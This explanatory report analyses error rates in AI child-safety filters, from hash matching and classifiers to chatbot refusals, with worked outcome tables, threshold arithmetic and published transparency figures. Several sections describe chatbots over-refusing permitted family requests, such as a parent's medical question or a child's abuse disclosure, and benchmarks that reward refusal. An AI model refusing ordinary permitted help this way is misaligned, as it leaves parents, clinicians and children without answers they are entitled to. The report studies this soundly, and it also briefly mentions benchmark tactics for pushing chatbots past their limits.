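# Base rates and false alarms in AI safety filters for child-related requests

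## What child-safety filters do and how their errors are counted

A child-safety filter is an automatic check that an AI service uses to block, refuse, flag or report a request, an image or an account in order to stop the sexual exploitation of children. Filters look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or other content that show the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child, and for attempts to obtain or produce it. They sometimes also stop harmless people. For example, a father might tell a chatbot that his three-year-old daughter has had a sore, red vulva since she started swimming lessons, and ask whether to use a barrier cream or take her to a doctor. A nurse on a telephone helpline would answer this question, but the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss sexual content involving minors.

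The father's question is a family request, meaning a harmless request about a child from a parent, relative, teacher, clinician or someone in a similar position. A filter that flags it has raised a false alarm. The people affected seldom learn which check raised it. In *Content Policy Flagging is getting out of hand*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a fiction writer complained of a red warning on a scene in which a parrot gets loose in a school cafeteria, and guessed that merely mentioning children had triggered it. Another user answered that ChatGPT doesn't disclose a warning's category to the user or the model. Parrot stories posted in reply, one of them much more violent, drew no flag. The writer's guess may be right, but nobody in the thread could check it.

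Some filters instead keep unsuitable material away from users who are themselves children. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes one such setting, which is on by default for teenagers' accounts and makes the chatbot more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay and extreme dieting. These settings are relevant to this report only when they block a family request, as might happen if a sixteen-year-old asked for advice about a little brother's body.

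### The layers

A large service runs several filters in sequence, and they differ in the input they examine and what happens when they flag something.

The oldest layer compares uploaded images and videos with material that someone has already verified as abusive. Software reduces each file to a short digital fingerprint, called a "perceptual hash", and looks for a near match on lists from bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of this material, and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, says the method can recognise a known file even after someone has resized, compressed or otherwise altered it. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009,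 dominates this market. Matching ignores words, so the father's typed question cannot set it off. A new family photograph should not set it off either, unless its fingerprint happens to resemble a listed one or the list contains a wrong entry.

Matching cannot find abusive pictures that no one has catalogued, so services also use classifiers, models that estimate from the picture itself whether it is CSAM. François and colleagues describe two ways to build one. Some developers train a model directly on confirmed CSAM. Because possessing that material is a crime in most places, others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and infer from the two results whether a picture is CSAM. Models trained on CSAM can detect abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit, which the combined detectors tend to miss. Customers often cannot find out which kind a vendor is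 selling.

An image classifier typically returns a score or a ranking, which somebody then has to turn into a decision. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for one commercial product, the software converts the picture into a list of numbers, deletes the picture, and uses the numbers to compute a confidence between 0 and 1. Google's tool instead assigns a priority for human review. A person is then supposed to review the result. OpenAI released its own image classifier in November 2026, free to approved organisations. Applicants had to show that they could review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source safety tools.

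Text goes through its own classifiers, which are the first layer to check the father's question. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model with a category named "sexual/minors", defined as "sexual content that includes an individual who is under 18 years old". The definition has no exception for sex education and wellness, although the one for general sexual content does. The category covers only text, so a picture sent without words scores zero. For each text, the model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for every category. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block, but developers may use them to block the text, send it to a reviewer, or act against the account.

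Safety categories mostly describe what a text contains. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, audited 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, the lists of harms that classifiers, benchmarks and usage policies work from. They coded 104 as describing a property of the model's output and only 25 as describing the user's intent. No category covered a child telling a chatbot about being abused by someone else. A text classifier may therefore have a label for abuse but none for disclosing it. Every classifier in the audit produced flags meant to block, filter or refuse.

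The chatbot also acts as a filter, because developers train it to decline harmful requests. It assesses each request while writing its answer, taking the earlier conversation into account. This layer produces no score that an outsider could inspect. Its alarm is a refusal, and refusing a harmless request is usually called over-refusal. To the father, a refusal by the model and a block by a separate classifier can look much the same, so it is hard for outside testers to tell which one they have measured.

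Many services also check the model's output. In ChatGPT's image generator, OpenAI runs a monitor over all input text and images and again over the finished picture, and blocks generation or display if either check fails. For text, OpenAI warns developers that even a refusal or a careful answer about safety can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. False alarms therefore add up across layers, because the father gets his advice only if his question passes the input check, the model answers it, and the answer passes any output check.

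The last layer acts on the account, with consequences that vary widely even within one company. For ChatGPT in general, OpenAI says it typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked answer, with bans in "a very limited set of circumstances". The rule for CSAM is much harsher. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) commits the company to reporting all instances to NCMEC, requests as well as uploads, and to banning the accounts immediately. Its human experts review a case only after a classifier has flagged it. In November 2026, the company added intermediate steps for people who try to find abusive material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the user gets a warning and a referral to specialist help, loses the flagged conversation, and cannot use ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated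 violations may bring longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lists warnings, changes to the user's prompt and account restrictions, with bans for severe or repeated abuse.

Anthropic breaks down its reports to NCMEC by the layer that led to them. Of the 15,079 reports it sent between January and June 2026, 12,614 came from matching and 2,018 from its classifier for new images. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. These three figures add up to 254 fewer than the total. About 97% of the reports began with a picture or a video, so they are evidence about image scanning. A typed question that a text classifier blocked or the model refused would not appear in them.

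### The outcome table

Any of these filters can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, so a table with four cells covers every outcome. In an invented example, a developer tests a text filter on 2,000 requests, of which experts have judged 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless. The filter flags 900 of the abusive requests and one of the harmless ones.

| Invented test set | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
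|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 900 (detected) | 100 (missed) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1 (false alarm) | 999 (rightly passed) | 1,000 |
| Total | 901 | 1,099 | 2,000 |

Four measures come straight out of the table:

- The detection rate is the share of abusive requests that the filter flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Engineers also call it recall, and in medicine it goes by the name of sensitivity.
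- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter flags, here 1 out of 1,000, or 0.1%. Medical papers usually give the complement, specificity, which is 99.9%.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are abusive, here 900 out of 901, or 99.9%. The medical term is positive predictive value.
- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all the requests that are abusive, here 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%.

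Specificity and precision both come out at 99.9% in the invented test, but they measure different things. Specificity is the share of harmless requests that the filter leaves alone, while precision is the share of flagged requests that are abusive. The two figures are nearly equal here because the developer included equal numbers of harmless and abusive requests and the filter caught most of the abusive ones. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate each use a single row of the table, so adding more harmless requests of the same sort would change neither. Precision uses both rows, and it falls when abusive requests are rare, as they are in ordinary traffic.

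Published figures do not always come with these names, so readers have to work out which count was divided by which total. Three companies tried OpenAI's new image classifier before its release, and Newsroom America reported a figure from each. At fal, a platform for image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is a precision. The moderation company SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a detection rate for one type of material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. This is neither a precision nor a detection rate, because a ban is a decision about a user and might not follow even from a correct flag.

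A single detection rate can also hide differences between racial groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) notes that on OpenAI's own test images, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive pictures tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

### Moving the threshold

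In the table, a request is either flagged or not. But most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a request is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also stops more harmless people.

Suppose the developer in the invented example lowers the threshold, and the filter now flags 950 of the abusive requests and 10 of the harmless ones. Misses fall by half, from 100 to 50, but the false-alarm rate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Precision hardly changes and is still 99.0% (950 out of 960). A developer who looked only at precision on this test set would think the change had almost no downside, although the filter would now flag harmless requests from ten times as many parents.

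A better classifier can raise fewer false alarms without missing more abuse. OpenAI estimated that its new image classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52%, precision must rise by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. This fits OpenAI's description of flagged images as about twice as likely to contain abuse. The ratio does not give the precision itself, since a rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 45% to 90% would both fit it.

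Outside developers set many of the thresholds for text filters, with little information to guide them. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one developer asked whether to let through flagged content that scored under 50%, or to set a separate threshold for each category, with zero tolerance for "sexual/minors". A reply suggested that OpenAI should include its own cut-off in the results so that developers wouldn't have to guess it. OpenAI also keeps upgrading the model behind the scores and warns that custom policies may need recalibration, so a threshold that works today may stop working. François and colleagues describe the same problem with image tools, where teams that lack figures on a classifier's errors set thresholds wrongly and send reviewers to the wrong cases.

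The right threshold also depends on what a flag triggers. A service can use a fairly low threshold if a flag only moves an item up a reviewer's queue, but it needs a much higher one if a flag closes an account.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

Each of these rates needs a unit, and services use several. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, covering 74,559 pieces of content. Although the totals are close, reports and pieces of content don't correspond one to one. According to OpenAI's notes, one report may contain several items, the same item may be reported several times if it turns up in different accounts, and some reports only supplement earlier ones. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content. None of these four figures measures how many people OpenAI reported or how many errors it made.

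A filter's false-alarm rate depends on whether false alarms are counted per request, per conversation or per account. At its original threshold, the invented filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of 20 requests is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. For an account that sends 1,000 harmless requests, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A paediatric nurse who asks about children's bodies every day would probably get many false alarms, while someone who uses the chatbot for spreadsheets would get none. The share of accounts affected would therefore be lower than 63%, but some of those accounts would get more false alarms than the independent calculation predicts.

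Precision can also change a lot depending on whether flags are counted by message or by account. In another invented example, ten abusive users each send 50 messages that the filter flags in a week, and 100 parents each have one message wrongly flagged. Counted by message, 500 of the 600 flags are correct, a precision of 83%. Counted by account, 10 of the 110 flagged users are abusive, a precision of 9%. If the service suspends users after one flag, the precision of its suspensions is 9%, even if its engineers report 83%.

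## Why ordinary family requests set the filters off

A paediatric nurse gets more false alarms than someone working on a spreadsheet because her questions resemble the requests that filters are meant to block. This resemblance has several causes, and more than one can apply to the same message. Companies seldom explain individual blocks, so the evidence comes mostly from category definitions, published instructions and tests on related subjects. Very little of it directly measures how filters handle family requests.

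### The same words and pictures

A mother asking what to put on nappy rash has to mention a baby and a part of the body that clothes usually cover. Abusive requests also mention children and parts of the body. The two kinds of request differ in purpose, but the text often gives little sign of it. The mother has no reason to write that her interest is medical, because that is obvious to her.

The same picture can serve both innocent and abusive purposes. A grandmother might post a photograph of a toddler in the bath as a family souvenir, and an offender might save the same file from her social media page. A classifier that examines only the picture, even a better one, can't tell these two uses apart, because identical inputs get identical scores. The developer can only choose whether to flag both or neither. Most family requests do differ from abusive ones, though, and whether the filter wrongly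 flags them depends on which features of the request it relies on.

### Learning the topic instead of the intent

A text classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. If most of the training examples that mention both a child and the body are abusive, the classifier can score well by treating that combination as a warning sign, regardless of the writer's intent. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A classifier that relied on this shortcut would tend to flag harmless questions about puberty, because almost all of them mention both a child and the body.

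OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a related fault in hate speech detection. The moderation model may be biased in how it treats mentions of particular demographic groups. To reduce the bias, developers wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either the name of a group, which made the sentence hateful, or a random object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. Adding 69,000 artificial examples to an earlier version raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. The document mentions no comparable set of sentences about children's bodies.

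There is broader evidence that models react to wording when they should be judging something else. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models under three rules. One forbids strongly offensive wording, another forbids harmful intent, and the third forbids usable instructions for causing harm. A question about how to get away with murder breaks the rule on intent but not the rule on instructions, because it contains no instructions.

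The texts came from four public collections of online comments, posts and chatbot conversations. Labelling them all by hand under each rule would have cost too much, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording and procedural detail, and used fixed thresholds to turn the scores into verdicts. Five people then independently labelled 200 of the texts. Their majority verdict matched the one derived from the scores in 82% of cases for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions.

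The wording rule exempts mild, joking and quoted language, but the models often flagged it anyway. On a sample of 20,000 online comments, they caught 83% to 94% of those that broke the rule, but only 57% to 63% of their verdicts were right, and most of the errors were false alarms. The models also confused the intent rule with the instructions rule. When these two rules called for different verdicts on the same text, no model got both right more than 53% of the time in any collection. On real chatbot conversations, the best model got both right 17% of the time.

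The researchers did not choose texts to represent parents or clinicians, so these percentages don't apply to family requests. But a model that reacts to wording when the rule concerns something else could easily misjudge the father's question about his daughter. It could also miss abuse. Under the intent rule, Gemini caught only 25% of the offending comments and GPT-5.2 only 33%.

Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, found that keywords mattered in ChatGPT too. They set up a child's account with parental controls on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote questions in a child's voice for different age bands and seven risk areas, including pornography, physical harm and health advice. After an automatic procedure revised the questions, human testers typed a selection into the ordinary ChatGPT website and watched the linked parent's inbox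 for alerts. ChatGPT 5 judged the answers, and people reviewed every answer it marked as inappropriate and a tenth of those it passed.

Ersoz and colleagues define overblocking as the share of harmless educational prompts close to a risk area that were refused or strongly blocked, and they describe overblocking as common. Their examples are anatomy homework, history questions that quote slurs, and advice on how not to get hacked. Keywords from the risk area produced the most overblocking, even when the prompt was clearly educational. A twelve-year-old with a worksheet on puberty could hardly avoid such keywords, and the child's parents would not hear about the block.

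The article describes overblocking as common, but it shows the rates only in a shaded chart and gives no percentages in the text, so the frequency is hard to judge. A model wrote the prompts, and no specialist in child development checked whether real children would write that way. The researchers add that some services may prefer a refusal where they themselves would want a careful answer. The study covers children's own questions, so it is only indirect evidence about parents and clinicians.

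User complaints about trigger words are weaker evidence still. In *False Prompt Blocks*, a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, Mr_Who_Are_You complained that "boy", "adolescent" and similar words caused any prompt to be denied as inappropriate. If that were true, a request for a picture of a boy flying a kite would fail. Someone replied asking for the complete prompt and the name of the model, but the thread ends there, so it is unclear whether those words or something else in the prompts caused the blocks.

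### Who is asking, and why

A nurse on a telephone helpline would settle most doubts with a question or two, such as how old the child is and how long the skin has been red. A classifier that scores a single message can't gather more information this way, and it can't take into account that the writer is a father, a school nurse or a foster carer unless the message says so.

Child-safety professionals who took part in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) pointed out that a message can look safe in isolation and still be worrying, as when a teenager who earlier mentioned failing a test asks a chatbot for the tallest bridges in the city. For family requests, the missing context would more often be reassuring. A question about a child's genitals is less worrying after three messages about a doctor's appointment. The study suggests that practitioners could help developers decide when a chatbot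 needs such context and what it should ask to get it.

Users can also lie about their reasons for asking. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, includes instructions for simulated children who push against a chatbot's limits, and some of the listed tactics involve giving an innocent reason. A pupil with a real assignment would give the same reason. If developers train a model to discount such statements, honest users lose their main way of explaining themselves.

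Some developers tell their models not to assume an innocent explanation when context is missing. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in the Claude apps. When a request is for content aimed at a minor, Claude must take the wording at face value and may not, for example, read amorous language as platonic. A grandmother who asks for a Valentine's verse for her grandson without mentioning their relationship might therefore get a refusal.

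The instructions also make one false alarm likely to lead to another, because once Claude has refused something on child-safety grounds, it must approach every later request in that conversation with "extreme caution". Errors under such a rule are therefore not independent, although the calculation for a conversation of 20 requests assumed they were.

Sometimes a worried parent provides context that misleads the model. A mother might paste in her son's chat with a new online friend and ask whether it is grooming, meaning an attempt to win a child's trust in order to abuse the child. In *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, Prosser and Edwards (2024) tested six models, including ChatGPT 4, Gemini and Claude 3 Opus, on questions like this. They used eight real chats, none of which involved grooming. Four were between adults and four between people who gave their ages as under 18. In each group,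 two chats were innocuous and two were sexually explicit. They asked every model eight questions about each chat, ten times per question, which produced 3,840 answers.

Asking whether a participant was at risk of online grooming, instead of just at risk, led the models to find grooming more often and to invent evidence for it. The researchers scored each answer from −2 to 2. For one participant in an innocuous chat between two minors, Claude 3 Opus averaged 1 on the general question, the score for correctly finding no risk but with poor analysis. It averaged −1 when the question named grooming, the score for wrongly finding a possible risk. In the other innocuous chat between minors, it interpreted a girl liking Justin Bieber's music as a sign that she sought male approval.

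Both versions of ChatGPT blocked the two explicit chats between minors every time, warning of content violations without giving a reason. Caution is easier to defend here, since one pair gave their ages as 17 and 14 and nobody could verify either age. But a teenager who needed advice about such a chat would have got none, and Prosser and Edwards thought warnings about account restrictions could discourage vulnerable users from seeking help. Companies have long since replaced all six models, so the scores don't measure current ones.

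### Broad definitions

Developers specify what a classifier should flag by writing categories, and some categories cover family requests if read literally. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the categories of several guard models, which check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. One category is "Content describing or enabling child sexual abuse". If a thirteen-year-old tells a chatbot that her stepfather has been touching her and asks what to do, her message fits this category because it describes child sexual abuse. In the audit by Egal and Taskin, no taxonomy had a separate category for a disclosure like hers.

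The same list has a category for specialised advice, including medical advice. The father's question about barrier cream could fall under it, so a block doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier read the question as sexual. *GLiGuard* (2026), another guard model, has a child-safety category for content that "sexualizes, exploits, or endangers minors". A parent who writes that a toddler has just swallowed a button battery is describing a child in danger, and the message could be flagged for that reason. Other definitions leave nearly everything to the judgment of whoever applies them. Egal and Taskin list one from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, that reads "Unacceptable responses concerning sexual content".

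OpenAI's general category, "sexual", covers content that is "meant to arouse sexual excitement" or that promotes sexual services, with an exception for sex education and wellness. The one-line definition of its "sexual/minors" category contains neither that exception nor any mention of purpose.

That line is ambiguous. "Sexual content" may have the same meaning as in the general category, in which case the exception carries over and a lesson on puberty for eleven-year-olds falls outside both categories. Or the line may stand alone and cover any text on a sexual subject that involves a minor, including the lesson and the girl's disclosure. The wording doesn't show how the model behaves, because the model learned from labelled examples, and the people who labelled them may have had much fuller guidance than one line. A test on harmless sex-education texts that mention minors would settle the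 matter, but OpenAI's document doesn't report one.

Outside developers who use the moderation model have to guess which reading applies. For example, a school that builds a homework helper might block everything flagged as "sexual/minors", assuming the exception for sex education also covers that category. If it doesn't, the school's biology lessons could set off the filter.

### Nudity plus age

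Image filters that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, the design that François and colleagues described, can misclassify bath-time photos as CSAM even when both detectors are correct. The photo does show a naked young child, but nudity and youth together do not amount to sexualisation. More accurate detectors would only increase the filter's confidence in the wrong classification.

The written rules of some newer image filters also count child nudity as sexualisation. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a research project on filters that follow a written policy, defines a child sexual safety risk as the sexualisation of minors, including child nudity. Its sample policy for social media allows medical and educational content but treats any sexualisation of minors as an absolute block. A photo of nappy rash that a mother wants to show a doctor falls under both rules, and the word "absolute"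 suggests that the block takes precedence.

In *SafeVision* (2025), another research system, the category for sexual content involving infants and toddlers includes images that show their genitals. The mother's photo would fit that description too. The rules for adults make more allowance for harmless nudity and exclude sumo wrestlers and works of art from adult content.

Narrower wording is possible. *ProGuard* (2025) limits its category for minors to a "sexualized context", which should exclude a bath photo. But the photo might still fall into a neighbouring category for explicit depictions of genitals, which has no age limit. *SafeLens* (2026), a video filter, instructs its model to flag the sexual exploitation of minors and, a few lines later, to allow non-sexual contexts such as breastfeeding and art, along with dancing, gymnastics and sport.

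All four are research systems, and their definitions show only what their designers asked for. A model might fail to apply a written exception, or pass a bath-time photo that its rules appear to forbid. Zhang and colleagues' findings give reason to expect some of both, although their tests used text.

### Training that rewards refusal

Chatbots learn when to refuse from examples, and those examples can be mostly refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined a public collection of 2,163 safety-training responses and found that 1,922 of them (89%) were refusals with a stated reason. Some imbalance is natural in a collection made to teach refusal. But if a model's training rarely includes sensitive words in requests it should answer, it has little chance to learn the difference between a question about nappy rash and a request it should decline.

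Test scores can reinforce needless refusals. *MinorBench* (2025) gives 299 risky prompts to models acting as assistants for children and counts a higher refusal rate as better, so a model that refused every message would score 100%. In this test, refusals also depended heavily on the developer's instructions. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of the prompts under one system prompt and 97.0% under another. These figures do not measure how many harmless questions the stricter prompt would have blocked.

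Refusals are not always safe for children. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* reports that tests which reward high refusal rates may favour behaviour that its child-safety experts considered harmful. For example, if a girl has just disclosed abuse and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss sexual content involving minors, it avoids producing harmful text but doesn't tell her whom to call.

Some of this caution is deliberate. Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse a request if it notices itself reframing the request to make it appropriate. It also forbids Claude to define slang or acronyms used to trade CSAM, because knowing the terms helps people find the material. The rule makes no exception for a mother who has found an unfamiliar acronym on her daughter's phone. She also wouldn't learn which word caused the refusal, since Claude must state the principle behind a refusal without revealing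 what triggered it. A teacher preparing a lesson on grooming can get a description of the typical behaviour with a few example phrases, but not a long annotated list, which an offender could use as a script.

A developer can build similar caution into a classifier's threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a "safety margin" of content that the filter blocks even though it is very likely benign. An update made the classifier trigger on far fewer harmless biology requests. If child-safety classifiers have such a margin, they block some parents' requests by design.

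### What over-refusal tests have found

The best published figures on refusals of harmless child-related requests are much lower than one would expect from the complaints. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models declined harmless prompts in its child-safety evaluations. The prompts covered sensitive subjects but were appropriate to answer, and the company tested them in seven languages. It ran each model without a system prompt, as outside developers get it, and again with the system prompt of its consumer service, claude.ai.

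| Model | Refused without a system prompt | Refused on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.15% | 0.19% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.63% | 1.35% |

On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused about one harmless prompt in 600, and Sonnet 5 about one in 74. All four models refused more often with the system prompt than without it. For Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, the increase was larger than the stated margins of error. We would expect this if cautious instructions cause some false alarms, but the table doesn't show which instruction was responsible.

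These figures suggest that at least one company's current chatbots do not routinely turn parents away. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the refusal rate for everyday questions about children could be lower. But Anthropic wrote the test for its own models and does not say how many of the prompts were family requests. A refusal means that the model declined to engage, so a short, unhelpful answer might not count, and a block by a separate classifier would not.

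Anthropic's rates don't necessarily conflict with Ersoz and colleagues' claim that overblocking is common. Anthropic tested models for a service that accepts only adults, while Ersoz and colleagues tested an older version of ChatGPT on a child's account, where stricter settings are part of the product. Ersoz and colleagues also counted strong content blocks, not just refusals. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so comparing them can't show how much the technology improved in between.

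Any such rate also depends on who decides that a request was harmless. GLiGuard's developers reviewed its false positives and concluded that a notable portion were prompts the benchmark had wrongly labelled safe, such as questions about covert poisoning. Developers have an interest in reaching that conclusion, but their examples are plausible. Child-related requests would raise similar disputes. For instance, a question about how groomers gain a child's trust could come from a teacher or an offender.

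None of these studies sent real questions from parents, teachers and clinicians through every layer of a service and counted how many got a useful answer. There is no published figure for how often messages like the nappy-rash question, the bath-time photo or the girl's disclosure get one.

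## The case for accepting false alarms

Child-protection groups accept that every filter makes errors, but argue that having no filters would be much worse. A father who is refused can rephrase his question, search the web or ring a doctor, but a child whose abuser gets past a filter may have no other protection, and the abuse may go on for years.

### The cost of a miss

The harm continues after the abuse has stopped. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Online*, every new upload of a picture can revictimise the person it shows, and some material circulates for decades. The foundation argues that every barrier reduces circulation, despite the objection that offenders will simply move elsewhere. It does not expect any single technology to solve the problem.

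The size of the benefit is hard to establish. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) reviews voluntary scanning by messaging services. It concludes that authorities identified thousands of children and that millions of images and videos were removed from circulation. But countries count victims differently. Germany counted 19,344 child victims in 2024, including some in cases unrelated to the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, and found six that year from 18,276 reports.

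The European Commission thought it inappropriate to judge the EU's chat-scanning scheme by the number of children rescued, because abuse does such damage to each child. It saw no sign that scanning was disproportionate, though it said there was not enough data to decide. EU countries have since extended the scheme until 2028, with an exemption for end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

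The social network X shows what can happen when filters are weak. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give X's chatbot, Grok, a photograph of a real person and tell it to undress them, and some did this with pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced over about eleven days, The New York Times (2026) reported. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts Grok's total output in that period at 4.6 million images, which implies about 23,000 sexualised images of children. With only 101 cases in the sample, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

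Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had removed Grok's safeguards or never built them. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. X had rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" in one of its risk reports.

This is strong evidence against running an image editor with almost no filter. It is much weaker evidence about how strict a working filter should be, and refusing questions about nappy rash would not have stopped any of these pictures.

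### A flag as a reason to look

In 2023, a group of academics urged the EU to abandon plans to make companies scan for child sexual abuse. They doubted that anyone could soon build a system with an acceptable number of errors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies* replies that the academics never said what number would be acceptable. If they meant zero, it argues, radar guns, airport scanners and drug-sniffing dogs would fail the same standard. Societies still use those tools and add procedures to protect innocent people from the errors. The academics also warned that someone could plant false matches to frame a user. The Centre compares this to pulling a fire alarm when there is no fire. Societies punish people who do that, but they don't abolish fire departments because of it.

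Child Safety in Europe's *Fact-check*, a reply to critics of the same EU plans, says that when a new image is flagged, the company's own staff should check it first, and then trained analysts at NCMEC check it again. It calls it "highly unlikely" that both would misread an image. It adds that developers train the classifiers on innocent pictures as well as abusive ones, so that the classifiers learn not to flag a picture of a child in a bathtub.

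British regulators apply similar reasoning to intimate images shared without consent. Under the *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, a company may take down some matches directly if it is confident enough in its matching technology. Otherwise it should treat the match as a "reason to suspect" and review it. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* recommends more human review when a company sets its matching to miss as little as possible.

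These safeguards apply only if a flag goes to a person. When a chatbot refuses the father's question about his daughter's rash, nobody reviews the refusal, so it is final. Anyone defending the false alarm must then argue that it does him little harm, which is more plausible if the chatbot explains why it refused. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 parents about simulated chats between children and a chatbot. The parents wanted it to refuse some prompts, but with an explanation, and to ask questions when a child's intention was unclear. They were judging children's requests, not their own, though a parent with a sick toddler would presumably want the same.

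### The record of fingerprint matching

Supporters of accepting false alarms also point to experience. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection writes that the "false positive apocalypse" critics once predicted from Microsoft's PhotoDNA "has never materialized", and that its own staff use such tools to find and remove tens of thousands of images a day.

Companies' reports to the European Commission mostly support this. The percentages below are shares of flags or removals that turned out to be errors, not false-alarm rates.

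| Company | What it looked for | Errors in 2023 | Errors in 2024 | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Known CSAM, by matching | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Reviewers did not confirm the flag |
| Meta | CSAM, all methods together | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Meta reversed its decision after an appeal |
| Yubo | New CSAM and grooming | 20% | 13% | Moderators took no action |

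Google's figures are the most informative because they come from human review of flagged items. They imply a precision of about 99%, although the counts are small. Meta's error percentages are lower, but they include only errors that users successfully appealed.

The European Commission also cites an estimate, based on testing, that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than 1 in 50 billion. If that means items checked, Microsoft's 21.3 billion items over the two years should have produced less than one false match. Microsoft reported reversing decisions connected with 34 items, which is still a tiny number, and some of these may have had nothing to do with matching. But errors can also come from wrong entries on a list or mistaken human decisions, which a test of the fingerprints alone would not catch.

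Before training AI models on public web data, Amazon scanned billions of items for matches to known CSAM. The scan led to 1,098,047 reports to NCMEC in 2025, according to the company's letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee (Amazon, 2026). Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, so 99.6% of the reports were wrong.

An Amazon spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) said that the company intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Amazon also uses matching for Amazon Photos, its picture storage service, but there people verify the matches, and it reported 21,437 images in 2025. The good record of fingerprint matching therefore depends on strict settings and human checks as well as the method itself.

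The record is also a poor guide to how well classifiers work, because they have to judge new material. Among the companies in the table, Yubo, a social app, comes closest to that task, and between an eighth and a fifth of its flagged cases led to no action. But Yubo's filter checks what people send one another, and none of the figures in the table covers questions that parents type to a chatbot.

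### A threshold from two costs

The argument for accepting some false alarms can be made exact. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each possibility. Let p be the probability that a request is abusive, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Assume that correct decisions have zero cost.

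If the filter flags the request, it makes an error only when the request is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it lets the request through, the expected cost is p × C_M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

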